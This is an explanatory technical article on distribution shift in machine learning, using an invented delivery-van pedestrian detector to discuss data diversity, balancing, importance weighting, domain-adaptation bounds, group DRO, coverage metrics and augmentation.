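# Data diversity, sensor variation and synthetic data as protection against distribution shift

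## Distribution shift and the measures taken before deployment

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. In supervised learning, the most common case, each training example pairs an input *x* (such as a camera image) with the correct answer *y* (whether the image contains a pedestrian). Training adjusts the model so that its answers match the correct ones as often as possible. Developers then measure the error rate on examples they held back from training, and expect roughly the same rate in use. This expectation is reasonable if the inputs in use come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Distribution shift occurs when they come from a different one.

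The training distribution, $p_{tr}(x,y)$, gives the frequency of each combination of input and answer in whatever process supplied the training data. The deployment distribution, $p_{dep}(x,y)$, gives the same for the conditions of use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) observes that if nothing limits the difference between the two, learning from the training data is arguably pointless, because performance in use can be arbitrarily poor. It adds that inputs in use arrive without correct answers, so a loss of accuracy may be hard or impossible to measure once the system is running. Developers therefore have good reason to deal with as much of the problem as possible before deployment, while they still choose the data.

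### A pedestrian detector on a delivery van

Suppose a firm builds a delivery van with one forward-facing camera and a neural network that finds pedestrians in its images. Four kinds of condition affect those images. The time of day may be daylight, dusk, night under street lamps or night without them. The weather may be clear, rainy, foggy or snowy. The van may be on a residential street, a main road, a country lane or in a depot yard. The sensor state is the camera's condition at the moment of capture: clean and sharp, dirty, out of focus, or working at high gain (electronic amplification in poor light, which also amplifies noise). Even this coarse scheme has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. The finished vans will work all year, but the firm's first data come from two test vans that drove through residential streets in one summer, mostly in office hours, with drivers who wiped the lens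 every morning.

The delivery van is invented, but a similar system is well documented. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator and combines a camera with a radar. Its developers identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one ("ghost braking"), and required 93% accuracy in identifying pedestrians within 80 metres. To make a complete safety argument feasible, they kept the conditions close to ideal: rural single-lane roads, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, clear weather with the sun overhead, and no dirt on the sensors. The delivery van has to cope with nearly all the conditions they excluded.

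### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses the following definitions and gives the change from day to night as an example.

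| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p_{tr}(x) \neq p_{dep}(x)$ | $p_{tr}(y \mid x) = p_{dep}(y \mid x)$ | The training images show daytime streets; the van drives at night. |
| Label shift | $p_{tr}(y) \neq p_{dep}(y)$ | $p_{tr}(x \mid y) = p_{dep}(x \mid y)$ | A new route passes a school, so more images contain pedestrians, who look as they did before. |
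| Concept shift | $p_{tr}(y \mid x) \neq p_{dep}(y \mid x)$ | $p_{tr}(x) = p_{dep}(x)$ | The firm stops counting e-scooter riders as pedestrians, so identical images have a new correct answer. |

Medicine has more realistic examples of label shift and concept shift. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), label shift arises when the incidence of a disease varies between hospitals, and concept shift arises when doctors revise diagnostic criteria or clinical guidelines. The review ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift.

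The difference matters a good deal when planning data collection. Under covariate shift, the old examples remain correct but too few are of the right kind, so new ones help. Under concept shift, some of the old examples have become wrong. A million more images with scooter riders labelled as pedestrians would only reinforce the outdated rule in the model, so the firm needs new labels. Castro and colleagues likewise see no clear solution for hospitals with different annotation policies other than recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again. Diverse data therefore protects mainly against covariate shift and to some extent against label shift.

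Real cases seldom fit just one row of the table. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the definitions overlap unless covariate shift is also required to change $p(x \mid y)$. On the new school route, for example, $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same if every image is unambiguous, while $p(x)$ changes because a larger proportion of the images have people in them, so the example meets both the first definition and the second. Shifts also occur together, as in winter, when the light is worse and fewer people are out walking. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found it insufficient to assume pure covariate shift or pure label shift for common tasks, and analyses a mixed type that results when one follows the other.

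### The operating domain and the part of it that a model has learned

No one can prepare a van for every situation, so designers state the conditions in which it has to work. These conditions are its operating domain, usually called the operational design domain (ODD) in driving. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. The standard defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a particular driving system is designed, including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

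Hodge and colleagues divide data into three nested regions. The outermost, W (the world), is all the data that the system could possibly encounter. Inside it lies C, the operating domain. Inside C lies M, the part of the domain that the model has learned, which is always an approximation. M also has holes, labelled B, where the model makes errors even on familiar kinds of input. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images falls inside C but outside M. A sign that the model failed to learn because of how its developers set the training parameters falls in B.

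For the delivery van, a sandstorm would lie outside C. Fog at dusk on a country lane would lie inside C but well outside M, because the firm collected its data in summer, during sunny office hours. Type B is harder to foresee. The firm might have thousands of pictures of people under umbrellas and find that the network still misses them.

Data collection mainly addresses the area between M and C. Holes of type B may need a different model or training procedure, although the distinction is not sharp, since elsewhere in the review Hodge and colleagues also count insufficient training data among the causes of B. The outer border of C is a design decision, and it is vague. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a domain description can mention intersections, rain and pedestrians but can only be coarse, because the combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite and nobody can list every property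 of the world that will turn out to matter. They give the example of electric scooters, whose arrival nobody foresaw. Many data sets lack them, and a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

### Conditions in the world and readings from a sensor

A model never receives the street itself, only the output of a sensor. Abrecht and colleagues accordingly distinguish two distributions. One describes the domain in human terms, such as weather, road features and traffic participants; the other describes sensor data, such as pixels or the point clouds of a laser scanner, and depends on the first. Castro and colleagues make the same distinction for medical images with a variable *Z*, the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and *X*, the image that a scanner makes of it. In discrete form the relation is

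$$P(X) = \sum_z P(X \mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Either factor on the right can change without the other. As a camera ages, its readings of the same street change, so only $P(X \mid Z)$ changes. If the firm opens a depot in a snowier town and fits identical, equally clean cameras, only $P(Z)$ changes. In this second case the readings usually change too, since they depend on the world, but not always. If black ice looks exactly like wet asphalt, the image is the same for both. Both factors can also change at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a tumour-outlining model trained on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of older patients, then used clinically on ordinary scanners with patients of a different age mix.

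A data set can therefore be diverse in the conditions it records but uniform in the sensor used, or the reverse. For example, ten thousand hours of driving recorded through every season with a single well-kept camera would include a wide range of conditions but very little sensor variation.

A change of sensor is a little hard to classify in the table of shifts. Hodge and colleagues count blurred cameras as covariate shift, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) names differing scanners as a common cause of it. Strictly, covariate shift requires that the same pixels keep the same correct answer, and a sensor change can break this requirement. A faint dark smear from a clean lens is probably a shadow, but the same smear from a dirty lens may well be a pedestrian in a dark coat. The looser usage is common, and it does little harm as long as the pedestrian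 remains recognisable in the image.

### Where covariate shift comes from

Hodge and colleagues name four causes of distribution shift. The first is system faults, such as a camera that produces blurred images, a mounting that degrades and vibrates more, or software designed for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit. The second is environmental conditions beyond those the designers anticipated, such as heavier rain or thicker fog. The third is sampling bias, where the training data over-represent some conditions and under-represent others, often because the latter are dangerous or expensive to record. The fourth is a change of operating domain, such as importing a car designed for American roads into Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout are different.

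Sampling bias differs from the rest in that the data were skewed from the start, without any change in the world or the camera. Castro and colleagues describe several steps that look like good practice but can introduce it. Quality control that throws out noisy or low-contrast images has an effect similar to a change of sensor, because the model trains on clean images and is then used on dirty ones. The firm's drivers were unknowingly doing this with their cloths. Rebalancing the classes, so that images with and without a target are equally common, produces a form of label shift.

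Developers can prepare for some of these four sources of shift better than others. They can in principle correct sampling bias completely, because the affected conditions lie inside the domain and developers know roughly how often they occur. They can represent sensor faults in the data as far as they can predict them. They cannot prepare for unprecedented weather or a change of domain unless someone thought of the possibility early enough to include it.

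### What wider data can and cannot change

Collecting training images at night means that fewer of the dark conditions the van meets will be new to the model, although the van will still drive in the dark as much as before.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs, or of input-answer pairs, to which it gives non-zero probability (for continuous data, non-zero density). Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, list four possible relations between the training support $S_{tr}$ and the deployment support $S_{dep}$: they match exactly, the training support is wider and contains the other, the deployment support is wider, or the two partly overlap. They consider the last two more common nowadays, because of bias in data collection. In those two cases some deployment inputs lie outside anything the training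 distribution could have produced, and their share is

$$q = \sum_y \int_{\{x:\,(x,y)\in S_{dep}\setminus S_{tr}\}} p_{dep}(x,y)\,dx.$$

Here, "incidence of shift" means this share. It is narrower than the difference between the two distributions, which may be large even when *q* is zero if the data contain every condition but in the wrong proportions. How much harm the wrong proportions do is a theoretical question.

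The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates inside and outside the training support, $E = (1-q)\,E_{in} + q\,E_{out}$. In an invented example for the van, the error rate is 2% inside the support and 30% outside it, and *q* is 20%, so the overall rate is 7.6%. If the firm records enough night and winter driving to bring *q* down to 5%, and the model becomes as accurate in those conditions as it is elsewhere in the support, the overall rate falls to 3.4%. The model's error rate on the inputs that are still unfamiliar remains 30%, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

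Two cautions apply to this arithmetic. First, Abrecht and colleagues remark that a network may well predict correctly on an unfamiliar input, although a steady supply of such inputs makes mistakes more likely. Second, developers cannot measure *q* directly from the data. Fang and colleagues note that when two distributions differ, existing statistical tests are poor at detecting whether their supports differ as well. Developers instead estimate *q* from named conditions, for example by asking what share of the van's working hours falls into combinations of light, weather, road and sensor state for which they have no recordings. This estimate is workable, but it omits any condition that nobody thought to name.

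Developers have three kinds of measure for reducing the share:

- They can collect real data that are diverse and balanced, in other words data which cover the conditions of the domain, and their combinations, in proportions that suit the task.
- They can represent variation in the sensor, by recording with several cameras, mountings and lens conditions or by imitating their effects.
- They can add examples that no camera recorded. Augmentation makes new examples by transforming existing ones, for instance by darkening an image or mirroring it. Synthetic data come from a simulator or from a generative model, a network that produces new images.

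Augmentation and simulation produce variations that someone programmed or that a generative model learned from its training data, whereas real recordings also capture details that nobody specified. For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in varied real-world situations, rather than on a test track or in a simulator, to capture the low-level detail that a domain description leaves out. However, some situations, such as children running in front of fast vans, are too dangerous to stage for a recording.

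Two safeguards work during use instead. A run-time monitor compares incoming images with the training data and triggers a fallback when they look unfamiliar, while restricting use keeps the van off the road in conditions that its developers did not cover. Wider data enlarge region M, restriction shrinks region C, and monitoring changes neither but raises an alarm at the border.

### Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data

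Engineers commonly use four properties to argue that a data set is good enough. The definitions below follow Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson in *Sufficiency of training data*.

Data are *relevant* if they match the intended behaviour in the operating domain. A set of German road signs is not relevant to a system for British roads. Aerial photographs of streets would not be relevant to the van, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a sample requirement that would exclude them: each image should be from a sensor position representative of the one on the vehicle.

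Data are *complete* if suitable distributions and combinations of features occur across the whole input domain. SMIRK's developers specified this as ranges, including pedestrian speeds from 0 to 15 km/h and distances from 10 to 100 metres. But ranges for single features are not enough. If all the van's night images come from main roads and all its images of country lanes were taken in daytime, the data contain no country lanes at night. A model could also learn to treat darkness as a sign of a main road.

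*Balance* concerns the proportions of classes and features in the data set. Ashmore and colleagues call this an internal view, which treats the data set as an abstract object, whereas completeness is an external view, which compares the data with the domain. A data set can have equal numbers of each class and still be unbalanced in a feature that matters. *AMLAS* cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

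Data are *accurate* if measurement and labelling reflect the domain faithfully. Accuracy depends on the precision of the sensor, mistakes by annotators and faults in the software that collects and processes the images. For the van, one question is where exactly to mark the position of a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car.

The four can conflict. Hodge and colleagues take relevance to mean that the training set contains no data from outside the domain, so SMIRK's developers left out heavy snowfall. A strict reading of the same rule would also exclude images from cameras other than the one on the van. Abrecht and colleagues consider such a mismatch a safety concern, but they think images from other sensor types and mounting positions can be useful as a natural form of augmentation if developers handle them carefully.

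## What theory says about coverage and balance

A data set can contain every condition of the operating domain but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting is a standard statistical correction for this, and its derivation also shows when it stops working.

### Correcting the proportions with weights

The loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how wrong a model *f* is on one example, say 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk is the average loss over a distribution. Developers want a low risk in deployment, but their labelled examples come from the training distribution. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get from one to the other by multiplying and dividing by the training density. If $L(x)$ is the expected loss at input *x*, then

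$$R_{dep}(f)=\int p_{dep}(x)\,L(x)\,dx=\int p_{tr}(x)\,\frac{p_{dep}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}\,L(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{tr}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{dep}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}.$$

The deployment risk equals the training risk when each training example is weighted by the ratio of its input's deployment density to its training density. This requires that a given input have the same correct answer in both distributions, as under covariate shift, and that the training density be above zero wherever the deployment density is.

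Suppose the van's firm has 10,000 labelled images, of which 2% show night scenes, but 30% of the van's work will be at night. Suppose also that night images look much the same in training and in use, as do day images. Each night image then gets a weight of 0.30/0.02 = 15, and each day image gets a weight of 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71.

The weights correct the average but make it less reliable, because 200 night images now determine 30% of the result. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which Maia Polo and Vicente express as a share of the *n* examples:

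$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the van, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to 50,000, so the share is one fifth, and the 10,000 images are equivalent to about 2,000 images in the right proportions. If the loss on a single image varies as much by day as by night, 90% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 night images. Adding a thousand night images would therefore raise the effective number from 2,000 to 8,000, while adding a thousand day images would raise it by only about 19.

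Weighting by several conditions at once can reduce the effective sample size further. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features to the description of the input cannot raise its population value. If country lanes also made up 2% of the training images and 30% of the work, independently of the light, the effective sample size would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the training set, or 400 images.

If the firm has no night images, their weight is 0.30 divided by zero, which is undefined, and reweighting can't help because there are no night images to reweight. Reweighting can run into trouble well before that point. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, describes simple cases in which it fails, and gives guarantees that hold when the average squared weight is bounded. That average is the reciprocal of the effective share, so it is 5 for the van and grows without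 limit as the share of night images approaches zero.

### Weights in large neural networks

The derivation holds for any model, but the weights may have little effect on what large networks learn. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained standard networks with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights mattered early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached the same conclusion.

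Giving rare examples more weight loses much of its effect because a large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones. Once the loss on an example is close to zero, fifteen times that loss is also close to zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this formally by analysing which solution gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reaches when many solutions fit the data. Regularisation, which is any restraint that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, restores some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton find this perplexing, since the influence of the weights then depends on an unrelated setting. For the van, recording more night images is a much safer plan than giving more weight to the few that exist.

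### A limit on the error in a new domain

Weighting assumes that one rule gives the correct answers in both distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and asked how badly a classifier from one distribution, the source *S*, can do on another, the target *T*. For a yes-or-no task and any classifier *h* in the class *H* from which training selects, they prove that

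$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The version for practical use has a further term for estimating the divergence from finite samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The first term, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the classifier's error rate on the source. The second is half the divergence between the source and target inputs. Two classifiers in *H* may disagree at different rates on source images and target images, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference for any pair. Measuring it requires images but no labels. In practice, developers can approximate such a divergence by training another classifier to tell source images from target images. A high success rate means the domains are far apart.

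In the van example, the half-divergence is at most the difference between the two shares of night images. It is at most 0.30 if the firm has no night images, at most 0.28 if 2% of its images are from night, and zero if 30% are. The first 200 night images therefore reduce this maximum by only 0.02. That probably understates their value, because the bound covers the worst case and a network may learn a good deal from 200 images.

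The third term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in *H* achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in *H* does well in both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone offers no hope of a good result on the target. Computing λ requires the correct answers for target images, which developers lack when they prepare for a new domain. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes the term as non-estimable without target labels and notes that adaptation methods assume it is low. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) explains how to replace λ with the error of one domain's labelling rule on the other domain's inputs, but measuring this error still requires knowing both rules.

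Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can guarantee success in general without the assumption. Their simplest example places points along a line, alternating between source and target. Every source point has the answer 0 and every target point has the answer 1. Covariate shift holds, because no point has two answers. Placing the points closer together makes the divergence as small as one likes. A simple threshold can classify either domain perfectly, but the threshold that is best on the source is wrong on nearly all of the target. They also show that reweighting the source to resemble the target can help greatly in one task and do great damage in another, even though the two tasks look identical in the available data.

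The example is artificial, but in practice the firm can use a few hundred labelled night images to estimate an upper bound on λ. It trains one model on both domains and adds up the model's errors on held-out images from each.

### Three targets for balance

So far we have assumed that the training data should match the proportions found in deployment, but there are at least two other options. Suppose the domain splits into conditions *g*, each with its own risk $R_g(f)$, and condition *g* has share $s_g$ in the training data. Ordinary training then minimises $\sum_g s_g R_g(f)$, so choosing the shares determines which risk is minimised.

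The table splits the van's night work into streets with lamps (25% of all its work) and streets without (5%). The severity weights are invented. A missed pedestrian counts 1 by day, 2 under street lamps and 10 in the dark, where the van is likely to be moving faster and the driver behind it is likely to be unprepared.

| Target | Day | Lit night | Unlit night | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
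| Natural frequency | 70% | 25% | 5% | The average error per image in use |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | The plain average of the three error rates |
| Weighted by severity | 41% | 29% | 29% | The expected harm |

Sampling data at its natural frequency suits a product whose mistakes are all equally serious, but in safety work some mistakes do more harm than others. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure times severity, so a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a frequent one with mild consequences. They point out that ordinary training data capture only exposure. Developers can account for severity by weighting the loss function or by over- and undersampling the data. Giving each category an equal share of the data requires no estimate of frequency or severity, but the result depends on how developers define the categories. For example, splitting "day"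 into "sunny" and "overcast" would double the weight of daytime data relative to each other category.

Both alternatives, equal shares and severity weighting, leave fewer images for the common conditions. With a budget of 10,000 images, equal shares reduce the day images from 7,000 to 3,333. If the error in each condition were inversely proportional to the square root of its number of images, the day error would rise by 45% and the error on unlit streets would fall by 61%. Severity weighting would raise the day error less, by 30%, and reduce the error on unlit streets almost as much, by 59%. The square-root rule is only an assumption, and it overstates the loss, because a network that learns from day images what people look like can use some of that at night.

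Under the same assumption, even a firm that cares only about the average error should not collect images in their natural proportions, because the seven-thousandth day image lowers that error less than the five-hundredth image of an unlit street. The best number of images for each condition is proportional to the two-thirds power of its frequency, which gives shares of about 60%, 30% and 10%. The firm can correct the proportions afterwards with weights, which are modest in this case.

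### Training for the worst condition

All three targets fix the shares in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them during training so as to make the highest group risk as low as possible:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;R_g(f).$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, note that the highest risk on any single group equals the worst risk over all mixtures of the groups. A model for which this maximum is low therefore has low risk whatever the groups' proportions, but may not have low risk on a new group. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weight of a group with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then scales each update to the model by the current weight of the example's group. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

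They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading attribute often accompanies the label but doesn't determine it. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 faces belong to blond men. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions.

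Plain group DRO did little, for the same reason that importance weights lose their effect. On CelebA, the network fitted all the training groups, and its accuracy on the worst test group was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. With a strong penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training.

In a wider comparison of tuned models, Sagawa and colleagues also tried drawing each group equally often. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. The figures for CelebA were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling slightly reduced accuracy on the common cases, which lowered average accuracy by about two percentage points on each dataset. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ordinary training, with worst-group accuracy of 64.8% against 66.4%, while group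 DRO reached 77.7%.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 50 random settings for each method and added the CivilComments dataset. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The paper also tested discarding data until every group was as small as the smallest. The table gives the worst-group accuracies in per cent.

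| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Drawing groups equally often | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Cutting groups to the smallest | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On three of the four datasets, simple resampling matched group DRO to within run-to-run variation. Discarding data also made each pass through the data about seven times faster, and it hardly depended on regularisation, unlike the other methods. Discarding left only 224 Waterbirds images, 56 in each of four groups. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the tasks may be too easy.

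MultiNLI is the exception in both works. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that negation words help predict the label in only a small part of that dataset, so balancing it discards much useful data to remove a mild distortion. Sagawa and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt fixed weights. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, some set of weights always leads to the same solution as group DRO. For neural networks there may be no such set, and weighting by inverse group size is only a rule of thumb.

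Two details limit what the van's firm can conclude from these numbers. Ordinary training reached 63.7% on Waterbirds in one paper and 85.5% in the other, so some of the apparent gain probably depends on how carefully the researchers tuned the baseline. Every method also needed group labels, either for training or for choosing among the trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. So someone has to record which images show unlit streets, even if training never uses that information.

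### Counting combinations

Groups multiply quickly. A slightly finer scheme for the van has four times of day, five kinds of weather, six road types and four sensor states, which makes 4 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 480 combinations. Software testers have long faced the same problem, and they often settle for covering every combination of a few factors at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the *t*-way coverage of a data set *D* as

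$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal U^t|},$$

where $\mathcal U^t$ is the set of valid combinations of values for *t* factors and $D^t$ is the set of those that occur in the data. "Valid" excludes impossible cases, such as snowfall in a tunnel.

If all the van's combinations are valid, they contain 134 different pairs of factor values. One recording covers six of them, since four factors form six pairs. Full pairwise coverage takes at least 30 recordings, because there are 5 × 6 pairs of weather and road and each recording covers only one. Thirty recordings, a sixteenth of the full list, are enough if one chooses the other values well. Covering every triple takes at least 120.

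Thirty recordings would ensure that country lanes at night appear somewhere in the data, which covering each factor's range separately would not. They might still miss country lanes at night in fog with a dirty lens. Coverage also records only whether a combination occurs, so one image counts as much as ten thousand. It is better for finding gaps than for measuring how well the model will do, and anyone who offers a coverage figure as safety evidence has to show how it relates to performance.

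*Systematic Training and Testing* also describes a version that does not need a complete list of combinations. It measures the share of *t*-way combinations in one data set that are absent from another. The share is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the operational data and 1 if they contain none. The firm could compare a month of logs from a new depot with its training set to find which combinations are missing. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a data set with greater coverage produced a better model, but the evidence is thin. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) mentions published criticism of such measures in deep learning. It also notes that they require continuous quantities to be divided into steps, so the result depends on choices such as whether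 dusk is one step or three.

### How long a rare condition takes to appear

The firm can also simply drive and record whatever comes. If a condition has frequency *f*, the chance that *n* independent samples contain it at least once is $1-(1-f)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}\approx\frac{3}{f}.$$

If a condition occurs in 1 of every 1,000 images, a random sample needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including it at least once, and around 100,000 to include a hundred examples on average. Two independent conditions that each occur in 1 of every 100 images occur together in 1 of every 10,000, so a sample needs about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of including the combination.

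These numbers are optimistic because video frames are not independent. A thousand consecutive frames of one wheelchair user are closer to one sample than to a thousand. A domain also usually has more than one rare condition. If it has twenty, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 random images will miss one of them on average. Abrecht and colleagues warn in particular about heavy tails, where rare events are together too probable to neglect.

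Targeted collection avoids most of this waiting, since a driver who wants fog can check the forecast. But it finds only what someone thought to look for. Random recording is slow but may capture conditions nobody anticipated, which is a good reason to spend part of the budget on it.

### Shifts that coverage leaves untouched

More coverage does not protect against concept shift, such as the firm's decision to stop counting e-scooter riders as pedestrians. If riders are the only people in 4% of the images, any classifier gets each of those images wrong under either the old labels or the new ones, so the joint error λ is at least 4% no matter how many images with old labels the firm adds.

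A coverage figure also leaves out any condition that nobody listed. If the van's data contains all 480 combinations, its coverage is 100% whether or not it includes anyone in a wheelchair, because the scheme has no factor for how people move.

Misleading correlations are a subtler problem. The firm might stage its night recordings with its own staff, who wear reflective vests for safety, and two partner companies might do the same. The three collections would differ in town, weather and camera, but in all of them a pedestrian at night would appear as a bright stripe. A network that learned to detect the stripe would do well on held-out images from every source. Balancing would not help either, because the group of pedestrians at night without vests is empty, and calculating its weight would again mean dividing by zero. Balancing worked on Waterbirds because the data included some birds against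 the wrong background (56 water birds on land and 184 land birds on water).

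## What theory says about augmentation and synthetic data

Reweighting can't create examples of pedestrians at night without reflective vests if the data contain none. Augmentation and synthetic data can create similar examples, and the theoretical question is how much error those examples introduce.

### Augmentation as an average over transformations

To augment a data set, a developer picks a family of transformations *g*, such as small rotations or changes of brightness, and a probability for each. Training then minimises

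$$R_{aug}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_g\big[\ell(f(g x_i),y_i)\big].$$

Each recorded image contributes its average loss over all its transformed versions, and every version keeps the original answer $y_i$. In practice the training program approximates this average by drawing a new transformation each time it uses an image. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) divides the elementary transformations into photometric ones, such as noise, blur and contrast, and geometric ones, such as flips, rotations and shifts.

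The versions of one image form its orbit. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) analyses the case in which a transformed input has exactly the same distribution as the original. Let $h(X)$ be any quantity computed from an example, such as a model's loss on it, and let $\bar h(X)$ be its average over the orbit. The two have the same mean, and

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(X)]=\mathrm{Var}[\bar h(X)]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\,h(gX)\big].$$

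The last term is the variation within orbits, and *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that it vanishes from the augmented risk. Mirroring works this way for a pedestrian detector because a pedestrian is still a pedestrian when the image is flipped. If a fifth of the variance in the van's loss comes from the scene's left-right orientation, then 1,000 images and their mirror images estimate the risk only as precisely as 1,250 independent images would, even though there are 2,000 files.

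Mirroring harms a network that reads road signs, because the mirror image of a "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign but keeps the label "turn left". If the two signs are equally common and the program mirrors half the images, each picture appears equally often with either label, and no classifier can do better than 50%. This error is a bias, meaning that it remains however large the data set becomes. Many transformations cause bias only when they are too strong. Darkening an image slightly leaves the pedestrian visible, but darkening it too far leaves a black rectangle labelled "pedestrian", which can train a van to brake when nobody is there.

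The variance result also requires the transformed images to be as probable as the originals, and often they are not. For example, a mirrored image of a British street shows traffic driving on the right. Its pedestrian label is still correct, but adding it changes the training distribution. Developers preparing for distribution shift often want that change. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe it as expanding the support of the training distribution, and warn that unseen domains may still fall outside that support. A noon photograph darkened by software, for instance, still has noon shadows and no headlamp glare.

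### Domain randomisation

A simulator has settings ξ, such as the height of the sun, the density of the rain or the friction of the road. Domain randomisation draws them from a distribution ν and trains on whatever scenes result:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[R_\xi(f)\big],$$

where $R_\xi(f)$ is the risk under setting ξ. The aim, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), is for the real world to fall within the training support.

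A low average loss over simulated settings gives only a weak guarantee about the real one. Suppose there are *M* equally likely settings and one of them matches reality. Because losses are never negative, the loss in the matching setting is at most *M* times the average. If the van's detector has an average error rate of 0.1% over 100 simulated settings, its error rate in any one of them is at most 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover settings that are missing from the simulator.

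The best-known bounds concern control, where a model chooses actions by a rule called its policy. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) define the sim-to-real gap as the total reward of the best possible policy in the real environment minus the total reward of the trained policy there. With *H* steps and at most one unit of reward per step, the gap can't exceed *H*. They prove that for a finite set of simulators it grows only about as fast as $\sqrt H$, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. Their proof uses the same multiplication by *M*. They also show that no policy can improve on this growth rate in the worst case.

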